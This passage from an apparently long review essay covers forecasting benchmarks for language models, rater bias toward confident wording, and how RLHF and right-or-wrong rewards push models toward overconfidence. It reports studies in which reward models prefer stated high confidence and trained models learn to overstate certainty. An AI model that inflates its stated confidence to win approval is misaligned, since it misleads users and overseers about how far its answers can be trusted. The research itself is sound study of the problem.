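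The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, has an ensemble of models search for evidence and then combines their forecasts. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In a test of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

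Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the finding later that month. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but several of its points concern undisputed facts. The human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research had found that teams do better. The templates for dataset questions are now public, so AI developers can practise on them, which the human forecasters in 2024 could not.

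On market questions, the human forecasts aren't at a disadvantage for being old, because the adjustment compares each side with the market on its own questions. The comparison would still be unfair if the market were easier to beat on some questions than on others. Dominus found that the average forecaster comes closest to the market, or furthest ahead of it, when the price is near 50%. But correcting for the mix of prices in the human round changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

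A bigger weakness is the small amount of human data. Only 57 of the market questions from the 2024 round have resolved, and they count for half of the superforecasters' overall score. The 95% interval for their adjusted score runs from −0.035 to −0.002, so they may have beaten the market by a wide margin or hardly at all. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment fears that it will repeat the earlier design, in which people worked alone.

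### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus collects new human forecasts each season, which avoids relying on an old baseline. It scores a team of the top ten bots relative to a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
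|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The figures up to spring come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last interval in the table is approximate, calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer result. That result is no evidence that either team was better, but the contest could have missed a difference of several points in either direction. Good Judgment's July post quoted Metaculus as saying that professionals had led every season "by a large margin", which no longer describes the 2026 results.

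The team result depends on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot in the summer contest.

Metaculus also runs a Cup that anyone can enter. On 20 August 2026 a bot was leading it, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted AI agents in five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those agents. Ranks in an open contest depend heavily on which entrants are counted. In the spring Cup, a bot that Metaculus built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Among the 54 who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, in the bottom half.

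### How far copying the price gets a forecaster

A market price is often a very good forecast, and anyone can read it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. On market questions it outscored all the other models, including several newer ones.

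Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by only copying the market price. The table shows the market column of the index in August 2026. The two baseline-model rows are medians over ForecastBench's own runs, in which models were given the same questions with and without the market price.

| Forecast | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
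| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Exact copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Exact copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models barely did better than a coin flip. Adding the price raised their score by about 16 points, to 68.1, but they would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged. On its own, the 68.1 overstates the models' forecasting skill, because the gain came from the market price.

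Copying the market price works so well partly because half of the market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. A forecaster who repeats the price on these questions will nearly always have a squared error close to zero.

Dominus then tested each of 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. Two did significantly better, Cassi (adjusted score −0.0220) and the superforecasters (−0.0173), but neither result remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus estimates that about 90 of the forecasters could plausibly be level with the market, in which case chance alone would put about two of them significantly ahead.

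Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi can fairly be judged without the correction because the institute and Good Judgment had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark chose as its human standard before any question resolved, but less so for Cassi, which the institute named because it had topped the same leaderboard.

Dominus says that the 442 did worse than the price they were shown, but the test used the price on the due date, which is ten days newer. On 3,175 questions for which both prices are known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A model that exactly copied the price in its prompt would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the market on average, and with enough questions it would be counted among the 442. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries did no better than the price they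 were actually shown, though this count doesn't allow for luck. For the same reason, the leaders' advantage over the price they saw is probably larger than their adjusted scores suggest.

A high correlation with the market doesn't prove copying either, since two good forecasters with the same evidence should often agree. Good Judgment points to a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. According to the system's own explanations, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters put a September 2025 rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but one success is little evidence that they forecast better than the market. Compared with a forecast of 92%, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens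 and worsens it by 0.154 if it doesn't.

### Measuring what a model adds to the price

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, points out that subtracting the market's Brier score from each model's can't change the ranking of models that answer the same questions, because it takes the same amount from every score. This applies to ForecastBench's adjusted score, which shows whether a forecaster beat the market price but not whether a forecaster who lost to it knew something useful.

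A model's forecasts can score worse than the market's and still contain information that the market's prices lack. Suppose the market says 0.5 on every question in a series. A model says 0.99 on half of them, of which 70% come out yes, and 0.01 on the other half, of which 30% do. The model's Brier score is 0.294, worse than the market's 0.25, because it is far too confident. Replacing its forecasts with 0.7 and 0.3 would bring the score down to 0.21, better than the market's.

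Vaticinus Research, which also develops forecasting systems, therefore fits two statistical models, one that predicts outcomes from the price alone and one that uses both the price and the forecast. The forecast's contribution is the improvement in the average logarithmic score from the first model to the second. In the example, the contribution is 0.08 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. It is zero for a forecaster who copies the price. Adding any variable to a statistical model improves the fit a little by chance, so the researchers also subtract the gain they would expect from a useless forecast.

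They applied this to 370,972 forecasts by language models in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. On average the models added about 0.001 nats, and the figure did not rise from the GPT-3.5 generation to the GPT-5 generation. The superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in their one round. If the market probability were 0.5 on every question, a gain of 0.09 nats would correspond to knowing which questions had a true probability of 0.71 and which had 0.29. For a gain of 0.001 nats, those probabilities would be 0.52 and 0.48.

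The comparison reflects access to information as well as judgement, because many of the model runs had no access to news while the superforecasters could search the web. Outside teams' systems that do their own research added somewhat more than the rest, but Vaticinus Research calls this result fragile. The measure also needs so much data that it works for comparing whole groups of forecasters but not for ranking individual models. When the researchers split the questions in half at random, the model rankings from the two halves hardly agreed (a reliability of 0.09, against 0.87 for the Brier score).

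### Combining models with the crowd

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still improve on the market price when averaged with it, if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the price typically differs from the true probability by 0.1 and a model's forecast differs by 0.2. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best average gives the model a weight of 0.2 and lowers the mean squared error from 0.010 to 0.008. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the model is zero. Vaticinus Research cites a finding by Jeddi and colleagues that better models also agree more with the human consensus, so they may add less to the average than their accuracy suggests.

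Instead of averaging, many systems put the market price in the prompt and let the model adjust it. The baseline models on ForecastBench adjusted it badly and scored worse than an exact copy of the price. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) did better. It searches the web for up to ten steps, keeps a running summary of the evidence with a probability attached, and averages several independent attempts. Murphy compared it with a baseline that uses no language model, only the market price for market questions and the historical rate of yes answers for dataset questions.

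Over 400 past ForecastBench questions, Murphy's agent significantly beat this baseline, by 3.4 index points. Most of the evidence comes from dataset questions, where the baseline had no market price to use and the agent scored 4.5 points higher. On market questions the agent scored 2.3 points higher, which was not significant. It matched the market price in one of the two rounds tested and beat it by 5.1 points in the other. Cassi and xAI's Grok 4.20 did not significantly beat the baseline overall.

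Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, use the crowd at an earlier stage, as a training signal alongside the outcome. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a small language model with about a billion parameters, takes a question and another model's forecast and returns a distribution over the event's probability. The mean of this distribution is the new forecast, and its spread represents the calibrator's uncertainty about that forecast.

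The simplest version uses a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β). Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.07 and the second 0.20. A single outcome can't tell them apart, because the logarithmic score against it depends only on the mean. Dai and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, for the difference between the calibrator's distribution and the distribution of human forecasts. If people's forecasts cluster around 0.6, the calibrator learns a narrow curve, and if they are spread out it learns a wide one. (The version they tested mixes five Beta curves, so it can also represent a crowd with two camps.)

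They trained it on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that had resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. It was generally more accurate and better calibrated than standard recalibration methods. Training on the human forecasts as well as the outcomes consistently improved AUROC over training on outcomes alone. The width of the curve predicted the size of the errors better than stated confidence did.

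The second penalty can do harm if the crowd is biased on some kind of question, because it then pulls the calibrator's mean towards the crowd and away from the true probability. Training on outcomes pulls in the other direction, and the tests used outcomes, so a harmful bias should have shown up in the accuracy figures. Metaculus gives the spread of people's forecasts at one time, but for Polymarket the researchers had to use the spread of prices over the life of the market. That is an imperfect measure of disagreement, because traders can disagree strongly while the price stays still, and a price can swing because of news.

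### Good Brier scores from overconfident forecasters

All these rankings use the Brier score or a version of it, so a forecaster can make up for severe overconfidence by distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* calls this ability discrimination. Discrimination is easy to achieve on a benchmark with many nearly settled questions.

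Suppose a model forecasts 100 questions, 80 of them nearly settled. On those 80, it gives the likely answer 0.98 and is right 98% of the time. On the 20 hard questions, it gives its preferred answer 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.0196 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.066, or an index of 74, which is excellent by the standards of the market column and close to the superforecasters' result. If the model had said 0.7 on the hard questions, its score would have been 0.058. The overconfidence worsens the score by only 0.008 because it affects just a fifth of the questions, even though those are the ones where people most need a forecast.

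In real systems too, a better index can come with worse calibration. In one of Murphy's experiments, a variant of the agent had an index of 65.2 and an ECE of 0.126. The starting forecasts, which used the market price where there was one and 0.5 elsewhere, had a worse index of 63.1 but a better ECE of 0.117. With only 80 questions, the difference in ECE may be noise. Dai and colleagues cite three studies that found language models' stated forecasts are often overconfident. A model's place on the leaderboard therefore doesn't show whether events it gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Checking that takes a reliability diagram, preferably one that leaves out the questions the market had almost settled.

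### Leaked answers in tests on past events

Waiting for events is slow, so many developers test their systems on questions that have already resolved and try to hide the outcomes from the systems. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that such tests leak information about the future in many ways, which makes the test results hard to trust.

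A model may already know the answer to a forecasting question from training. Developers publish a date when a model's training text is supposed to end, but Karger and colleagues note that these dates are estimates and that post-training can add later knowledge. Web search can also reveal the answer, because a page with an old date may contain a newer update.

Murphy used four defences against leaks: a date filter on the search engine, a language model that removes suspicious results, a limit on the dates that data tools can return, and a block on sites that reveal the answers. A second model still flagged later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results. If an agent kept 20 results per question and leaks were independent, about a quarter of the questions would have at least one. Many leaks would reveal nothing about the answer, and Murphy says the defences can't guarantee a test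 free of leaks.

Small leaks matter because the best forecasters' scores are so close. If a system with a Brier score of 0.10 found the answers to 5% of the questions, its score would improve by 0.005, about the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions. Leaks also hide overconfidence. A model that has seen the result will assign it a probability of 0.99, so its confident forecasts will come true more often in the test than in use.

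### Disputed resolutions and questions that move together

Even with a live forecast, someone has to decide what happened. Professional question writers work hard on resolution rules, but sites still have to cancel some questions and settle disputes over others. One question that Murphy examined asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The site had changed the title of one article, but its maps were fixed images, and the question resolved to no. A forecaster had to predict both what the website would do and what would count as displaying the name. In such cases the label depends partly on a person's judgment, though that person judges the event and not the model's answer.

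Dataset questions are less open to dispute because a published number determines the answer. But agencies revise their figures, and ForecastBench always uses the latest ones, so the outcome used to score a forecast can change after the question has resolved.

Correlated questions make results look more certain than they are. Suppose a calibrated model gives ten statements a probability of 0.8 each, and all ten will be true if a ceasefire holds and false if it doesn't. The model will look miscalibrated on these statements either way. If the ceasefire holds, which has probability 0.8, the model looks underconfident by 0.2. If it doesn't, the model looks overconfident by 0.8.

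Milder correlation between outcomes is common. Murphy's 200 dataset questions produced 591 outcomes, because the same question resolved at several dates. If outcomes from the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 591 outcomes carry about as much information as 300 independent ones. For some comparisons, Murphy resampled whole questions, which accounts for this correlation. But Murphy resampled individual outcomes when testing the 3.4-point advantage over the baseline, so that advantage is probably less certain than the test suggests.

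The number of questions needed to detect a difference between two scores is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, as the forecasting company FutureSearch points out. The difference between the superforecasters' score and the market's had a standard deviation of about 0.065 across the 57 questions from 2024. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 0.0047, the current difference between Cassi and the superforecasters, would take roughly 770 independent questions that both had answered. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 3,100.

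## How human and model raters respond to stated confidence

Researchers still need raters because most of the answers people want from a language model can't be checked against an outcome. The correction for raters' mistakes described earlier assumes that raters are equally likely to accept a wrong answer however confident the model was. Raters can't see token probabilities, but they can tell how confident an answer sounds, and the assumption fails if they are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it sounds confident.

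### Errors that people miss in assertive text

The most direct test comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a subset of about 300 responses themselves. These are the shares of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

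| Requested tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Crowdworkers' share as a fraction of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

If the researchers' marks are right, the last column is an upper limit on how many faulty responses the crowdworkers caught. They therefore missed at least 43% of the faulty responses when the tone was cautious and at least 91% when it was assertive.

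The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 14 faulty responses out of 57 assertive ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and the tone changed the content, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Still, if the crowdworkers had been equally alert to errors in both tones, only about 2 of the 57 assertive responses could have contained an error, but the researchers found 14.

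An effect of this size would invalidate a calibration study that relies on raters. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time whether it sounds cautious or assertive, and raters pass every right answer, 43% of the cautious wrong answers and 91% of the assertive wrong ones. They then pass 83% of all cautious answers and 97% of all assertive ones. A model that gave these two groups confidences of 0.83 and 0.97 would look perfectly calibrated, although its confidence would be unrelated to whether an answer was right. If the two groups are the same size, raters pass an average of 67% of wrong answers. Correcting both pass rates with that average widens the gap between the groups, giving estimated accuracies of 48% for cautious answers and 92% for assertive ones.

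### How far people trust an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured trust by asking 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each person read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 from TriviaQA. The study checked the models' answers against reference answers, so it could compare people's estimates with whether the answers were correct.

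Of the participants, 122 saw ordinary explanations. The other 179 saw explanations the model wrote to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. The "matched" rows below include only ratings of explanations whose wording fit the model's own confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, people's trust, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
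| ECE, people's trust, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, people's trust, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, people's trust, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They also trusted GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 too much, though the ECE of their confidence in GPT-4o mini's answers was close to the model's own. Some of the excess trust may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked ones that spread the model's confidence evenly, and these were harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of them right, compared with 85% in a larger sample.

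Longer explanations raised trust but didn't help raters tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. Across the three models, the ratings were 25 times more probable if the longer explanations increase trust than if they don't (a Bayes factor of 25). But the mean AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and the model's confidence. That difference could be due to chance.

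Each step from "not sure" to "sure" also raised trust, with Bayes factors above 100 for all three models. That isn't foolish of the participants, because people who say they are unsure are usually more likely to be wrong. The matched rows show the benefit when the wording is informative. (The researchers tuned the match on the same ratings. Averaged over every setting they tried, the figures for GPT-3.5 were less good, with an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649.)

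This habit is useful to a reader, but it is harmful in a grader because the labels then partly reflect the model's own confidence. These participants had little other information to judge by. On the multiple-choice questions, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

People also seem to hear an answer with no marker of certainty as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people only the openings of answers, such as "I'm certain it's", to 106 questions about capital cities. The participants chose to rely on nearly 90% of both the confident openings and those with no marker of certainty, but on only about 10% of those that expressed doubt.

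### Model judges that mark down doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases of certainty or doubt to 2,000 answers to factual questions and had five model judges mark each version against a reference answer. Because only the wording around the answer changed, this separates tone from content better than either study of people did. The table covers the 1,000 answers from GPT-4, of which people had marked 844 right and 156 wrong.

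| Judge | Right answers passed, plain | Right answers passed, hedged | Wrong answers passed, plain | Wrong answers passed, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Four of the five judges were biased against expressed doubt, passing hedged answers less often whether they were right or wrong. GPT-4 Turbo passed hedged answers slightly more often. Expressions of certainty did not make the judges more lenient. GPT-4o passed 91.2% of the right answers when they sounded sure, slightly less than when they were plain.

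If 60% of a model's answers are right, GPT-4o, judging at the same rates, would mark 63% of all its answers as correct if they were worded plainly and 49% if they were hedged. Hedges added at random would therefore seem to indicate which answers were more likely to be wrong.

The researchers gave the same task to nine people, with three assigned to each wording, and each person marked 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. With about 300 marks per wording, the test could have missed a difference of five points, but not one as large as GPT-4o's. Having a reference answer therefore seems to keep tone from affecting people's marks, but it did not reliably do so for these model judges. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Even if a judge usually agrees with people on plainly worded answers, it may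 not do so on hedged ones.

The judges saw 823 pairs of replies to instructions and had to pick the correct reply in each pair without a reference answer. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both replies were plain and 88.3% when only the correct one contained a hedge. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Disliking a hedge without disbelieving it

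A rater may score a hedged answer lower because it is less pleasant or less useful to read, without thinking it is false. Much of the evidence about hedging concerns preferences of this kind, so it can't show that raters mistook confidence for correctness.

Zhou and colleagues looked for hedges in four datasets that developers use to train reward models, which predict people's preferences between two replies. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than confident ones, so they were not simply rewarding confidence.

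The hedged answers may have been worse, since nobody held the content fixed in these comparisons. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty on exam questions, 53% of the confident answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who judged only correctness would therefore also have rejected hedged answers more often.

That explanation can't apply to their test of a reward model, because they gave it only the openings of answers. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, ones that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first text. The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would then mean that people prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than the human data contain.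 The model had probably seen few unfinished sentences in training, so the size of the gap may not carry over to whole answers. The direction of the gap still matters, because developers can pass a penalty on hedging to the models they train.

In the study by Hosking and colleagues, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but assertiveness may not have caused the higher ratings, since good answers may simply strike readers as more assertive. An experiment with edited answers gives clearer evidence of cause. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's replies over GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives a weaker example, in which Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 1 to a job applicant who said "I try to" take feedback constructively. The paper attributes the score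 to the tentative phrasing, but the judge's explanation cited a lack of detail, and the reply was one sentence long.

### People as the yardstick for a model's confidence

People can also serve as a standard of comparison without grading anything. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) wrote 243 quiz questions, each with a series of clues that point to a single answer and get easier. Players who buzz early risk being wrong, but if they wait, the other team may answer first. Seventeen teams of experienced players competed against each other and against three language models in 93 live matches.

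Their measure, CalScore, looks at the model's guess after each clue. Let c be its confidence, let g be 1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let h be the share of human teams that have already answered correctly. Then

CalScore = 1 − r(mean of (1 − h) × g × c)

where r rescales the mean to lie between 0 and 1, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives two wrong guesses with a confidence of 0.5 and then two right ones with 0.9. Without the human weights its error is 0.40. If no team has the answer after two clues, half have it after three and 80% after four, the error rises to 0.55.

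The human teams affect only h. The reference answer determines g, so the model's wrong guess would still count as wrong even if every team shared the same misconception. The weights penalize confident mistakes most when people don't yet know the answer and are least able to catch them.

CalScore has two weaknesses as a measure of calibration. First, it isn't a proper score, because a model with a 0.6 chance of being right gains 0.2 times its stated confidence on average before weighting, and so does best by claiming certainty. Second, the weights favour the early clues, where guesses are usually wrong, so they would tend to lower the score of any player who improves as the clues get easier, including a person. All six models did score worse with the weights than without them, but Sung and colleagues take this as a sign of how far models fall short of people.

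The better evidence comes from 15 players who, after every clue, wrote down a guess and whether they would have buzzed. On most questions, they were more than 50% likely to buzz when their guess was right, while the models stayed below 45%. The players were also typically less likely to buzz when wrong. The paper concludes that people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

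"Calibrated" is used loosely here, because the players gave no probabilities and so have no ECE. The models' buzzes also depended on a confidence threshold that the researchers had set using easier questions. The writers had revised the questions until GPT-3.5 got the early clues wrong, preferably with high confidence, which puts similar models such as GPT-4 at a disadvantage.

### What "probably" means to a reader

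Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want researchers to evaluate stated confidence in its own right because users see only a model's text. When the model writes "probably" instead of a number, evaluators must first decide what probability the word conveys. Because readers interpret such words differently, *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) represents each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. For example, "maybe" could be a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which peaks at 0.5 and falls on both sides.

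Their version of ECE divides each answer among the bins according to that distribution. Suppose 30% of the distribution for "probably" lies at 0.6, 40% at 0.7 and 30% at 0.8, and a model says "probably" 100 times and is right 70 times. The three bins then receive weights equal to 30, 40 and 30 answers, each with an accuracy of 0.7, so the ECE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06. Treating "probably" as exactly 0.7 would give an ECE of 0 for the same answers and labels, so the 0.06 comes entirely from the spread of meanings.

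When confidence is stated in words, readers' interpretations determine the confidence being scored, while the label can still come from an answer key. Wang and colleagues used a survey of how radiologists understand such phrases to assign each phrase a distribution of probabilities. They then compared the wording of 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports on matching CT scans, which show more detail. Radiologists tended to be underconfident with phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident with phrases such as "likely". A phrase can't be adjusted by a few percentage points, so they suggest swapping words, for instance writing "may" instead of "likely" in some reports on fluid in the lungs.

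For language models, they also tried phrases and distributions that GPT-4o had generated, which gave better calibration than distributions from a survey of the public. With them, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.07 on science questions, against 0.18 when it stated a number. But a low error here shows that the model's words fit GPT-4o's own definitions, so a user who understands "likely" as the surveyed public does may still be misled. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also leaves readers out, using several language models to turn hedged wording into a score from 0 to 100.

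How people interpret stated confidence also varies by language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, recruited ten native speakers for each of seven languages. The participants read 80 answers in their language and gave a lower and an upper limit for the model's apparent confidence in each. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures to the most doubtful phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures to the most certain ones.

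GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so the Italian ones may have been stronger. The reported spread among readers is also probably too narrow, because Terranova and colleagues tried to remove careless participants by excluding anyone whose lower limit for a high-certainty phrase was below 40% or whose upper limit for a low-certainty phrase was above 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers, some of whom may have read carefully but understood the phrases differently.

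## Experiments that train models on approval or on outcomes

Raters' preference for confident wording makes test scores misleading. It can do more harm in training, because a model trained on their ratings learns to write what they like. Experiments show which probability a model learns to report when its reward comes from people's preferences, from an answer key, or from a score that includes its confidence.

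### Reward models that prefer confidence

RLHF usually has two stages. First, people choose the better of two replies to each prompt, and a reward model learns to give every reply a score R that predicts their choices. Its training minimises

−ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here σ(d) is the predicted probability that people prefer the reply whose score is higher by d, so a difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. In the second stage, the language model writes replies, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Neither stage requires data on outcomes, so if confident replies win more comparisons, for whatever reason, the model is rewarded for confidence.

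Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models reward stated confidence regardless of quality. They took pairs of replies from a public test set, each with a better and a worse reply, and appended a random confidence score to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When they compared two copies of the same reply that differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the reply was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse reply had a high score and the better one a low score, the models preferred the worse reply much more often than they did without the scores.

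To see whether this bias carries over to the language model, they trained Llama3-8B with PPO in several ways. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, with the models stating their confidence in their answers.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| PPO, no prompts asking for confidence | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.582 |
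| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| The same, with a retrained reward model | 0.771 | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO with an adjusted reward | 0.770 | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Ordinary PPO lowered ECE for Llama3-8B in 9 of 12 tests, although the paper says it made calibration worse. ECE rose in 9 of the 12 when some training prompts asked for a confidence score and the reward model's input included that score. On object-counting problems, ECE was then exactly one minus accuracy and AUROC was 0.5, as happens when a model states full confidence in every answer.

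Both remedies in the table do without answer keys. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that people chose and low confidence on replies they rejected. The second removes the confidence score s (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), scores the bare reply as r, and compares r with a running average r̄:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

This isn't a proper score because it is linear in s, so a model does best by reporting full confidence whenever the expected rating of its reply is even slightly above average. It also ties confidence to the reward model's rating of the reply rather than to correctness. ECE against the answer keys still fell, so the ratings must have carried some information about which answers were right.

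### Why right-or-wrong rewards produce certainty

When an answer key or a unit test exists, developers often give the model a reward of z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it doesn't discourage confident errors, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out.

Token probabilities do change under this reward, and they move towards certainty. Take 100 yes-or-no questions that look alike to the model, of which 60 have the answer yes. Training on the correct answers with the logarithmic score leads it to give yes a probability of 0.6. Under the right-or-wrong reward, a model that says yes with probability s earns

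0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

This is highest at s = 1, so the model becomes certain of yes on all 100 questions and is wrong on 40.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state a general version in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, in which the best policy puts all its probability on a single right response. That is slightly too strong, since a policy that spreads its probability over several right responses gets the same reward. But a policy gains no reward by giving some probability to other responses in case its first choice is wrong.

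The usual algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to each question and makes an answer more likely if its reward beats the group's average, and less likely if it falls short. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, followed a small mathematics model through 240 steps of this and found its token probabilities close to 100% for right and wrong answers alike. They trace this to two features of GRPO. The algorithm stops lowering a token's probability once the drop passes a set limit, and another term pulls fallen probabilities back up. (Increases have a limit of the same size, so the limit alone can't explain the drift.)

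ECE can improve while other measures of a model's confidence get worse. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and the ECE of its token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy moved closer to the model's already very high confidence. But a version of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, and AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

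### Likelihood training compared with reinforcement learning

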